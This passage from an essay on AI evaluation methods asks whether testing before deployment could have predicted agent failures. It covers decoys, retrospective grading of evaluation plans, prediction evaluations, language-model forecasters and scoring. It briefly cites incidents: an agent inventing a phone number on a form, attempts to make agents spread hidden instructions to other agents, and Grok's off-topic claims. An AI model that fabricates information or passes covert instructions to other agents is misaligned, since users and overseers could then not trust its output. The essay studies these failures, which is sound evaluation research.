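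Good decoys are hard to write. Evaluators will reject silly ones and appear to have more foresight than they do. Better decoys describe failures that competent people expected but that didn't happen, such as an agent spreading hidden instructions to other agents, which researchers tried and failed to produce in *Agents of Chaos*. A score of zero means only that the evaluator's sense of what was obvious doesn't distinguish the failures that happened from those that didn't. It doesn't make the evaluator foolish, because it can be sensible to test for something that never occurs.

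The participants must not have heard of the failures, and AI evaluators follow the news about agents, so the best time to run the experiment is after a field run ends and before its results are published. Four weeks would be enough, which is how long Kapoor and colleagues waited between telling Apple about their results and telling the public.

The main weakness is that the foresight group ranks tests for an hour, while a real development team would plan an evaluation for weeks. The group may therefore do worse than the team would, which would make the failure look harder to find than it was.

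### Going back to past cases

Once a failure is well known, it is too late to find experts who haven't heard of it. Researchers can still look at what people wrote before it happened, starting with developers' own evaluation plans. For a sample of incidents, they could obtain the plan in force before each one and ask graders to use the four grades described earlier to judge whether it contained a suitable test.

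The graders need decoys here as well. They could receive each plan with two unlabeled failures, one from the developer's own agent and one from a similar product. If 50 plans include a suitable test for 12 of the failures from the developers' own agents and 11 of the borrowed ones, the developers had little specific insight into where their own agents would go wrong.

Starting from incidents also makes testing look worse than it is. When a test reveals a failure and the developer fixes it, there is usually no incident to sample. The researchers would need records of problems that developers caught before release, but companies may choose to share only the plans that reflect well on them. A rule such as "every incident reported in 2026" would at least prevent researchers from picking convenient cases.

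Rerunning an old test is harder than reading an old plan because it requires the system as it was at the time. In May 2025, xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok, which then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A test of the same model with the previous instructions might have found nothing. Ezell and colleagues, who give this example, recommend that developers keep the records investigators would need.

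Dated forecasts are another source of evidence. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes collecting them systematically through "prediction evaluations", in which a developer sees the results of some tests and must predict the results of others. In the paper's main example, a regulator describes the new tests in detail, prevents the developer from running them and collects a yes-or-no prediction for each. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the developer does not understand how its model behaves in new situations.

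That benchmark works only if about half the answers are yes. If an agent fails 5% of the tests, someone who always predicts success will be right 95% of the time without understanding anything. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts, such as the model's size, which is a better standard for rare failures. He acknowledges that running more tests might be simpler. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, an earlier post he cites, expresses doubt that skill at predicting a model's behaviour on some tasks would carry over to the behaviour people most care about.

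To test the laboratory claim, the developer would have to predict the failures of a field run instead of the results of more tests. Williams and colleagues did something similar for chat by freezing their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved in use.

Language models could also serve as forecasters. A model whose training data end before an incident can't have learned about it, so researchers could give it a description of the agent's job and ask for a ranked list of 20 tests. They could repeat this 100 times at little cost. If a suitable test appeared in 60 of the 100 lists, that would be fair evidence that someone could have thought of it from what was publicly known. If it never appeared, that would be weaker evidence that no one could have, because an older model may be a worse tester than a person.

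This works only if the model really is ignorant of the outcome, and information can leak in several ways:

- The developer may have trained the model further on newer material after the stated cutoff date.
- A search tool may return pages that someone edited after the incident.
- The person who writes the description may know what went wrong and include the detail that mattered, such as a form that asks for a phone number.

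Researchers can guard against the last problem by using a description written before the field run, such as the run's original plan. They can check for the others by blocking web access and asking the model about unrelated events from just after its training cutoff. They can also compare its forecasts for incidents before and after that date. If the forecasts are much more accurate for the earlier incidents, the model may be reproducing outcomes from its training data instead of predicting them.

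Decoys again reveal a forecaster that predicts every failure. Suppose researchers describe ten possible failures, five that occurred and five decoys that did not, and ask a model for the probability of each. The penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure happened and 0 if it did not. A model that assigns 90% to every failure has an average penalty of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to each. If it assigns 70% to the real failures and 30% to the decoys, its average penalty is 0.09.

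### Judging a single claim

Most claims that a test would have caught a failure will never get a trial of any kind. A reader can still ask the person making the claim for five things:

1. **The test.** What task, environment and scoring would have revealed the failure? "More testing" is too vague to check.
2. **Its date.** Who ran it, proposed it or published a reason to run it before the failure happened?
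3. **Its cost.** How much would the search have cost, including staff time and tests that found nothing?
4. **The alternatives.** What else could the developer have tested with the same money, and why would this test have come first?
5. **A result that would count against the claim.** What would the critic have to see to change their mind?

One such claim is that a mock form would have caught the invented phone number in the App Store run. That test is easy to specify. The form demands a phone number that the agent does not have, and the agent passes if it asks for one. Scoring would also have been fairly easy, because the agent used a number reserved for fiction, which a simple program could recognise.

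The critic would find it harder to show that someone would have thought of the test before the failure was found. People had already published warnings that agents make things up, but the critic would need an earlier proposal to test for this on forms, or at least a good reason why someone would have made one. The cost depends on how much of the job the test repeats. Building and submitting the app cost $25, so 50 complete runs would cost $1,250, more than the original experiment. Starting the agent at the form would be far cheaper, but it would leave out the earlier work, which may have affected what the agent did.

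A laboratory could also have tested for many other problems instead of using the mock form. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors. The agent also lost track of its login details during the run and had to ask for help.

For the last question, the critic could agree in advance to run the agent on the mock form 50 times, with the same model and instructions. If the agent invented a number in ten of the runs, the critic would have good evidence that the failure could appear in a test, though not that anyone would have chosen to run that test. If the agent asked for the number all 50 times, its failure rate on the mock form would probably be below about 6%, and the critic should withdraw the claim that this test would have caught the problem.
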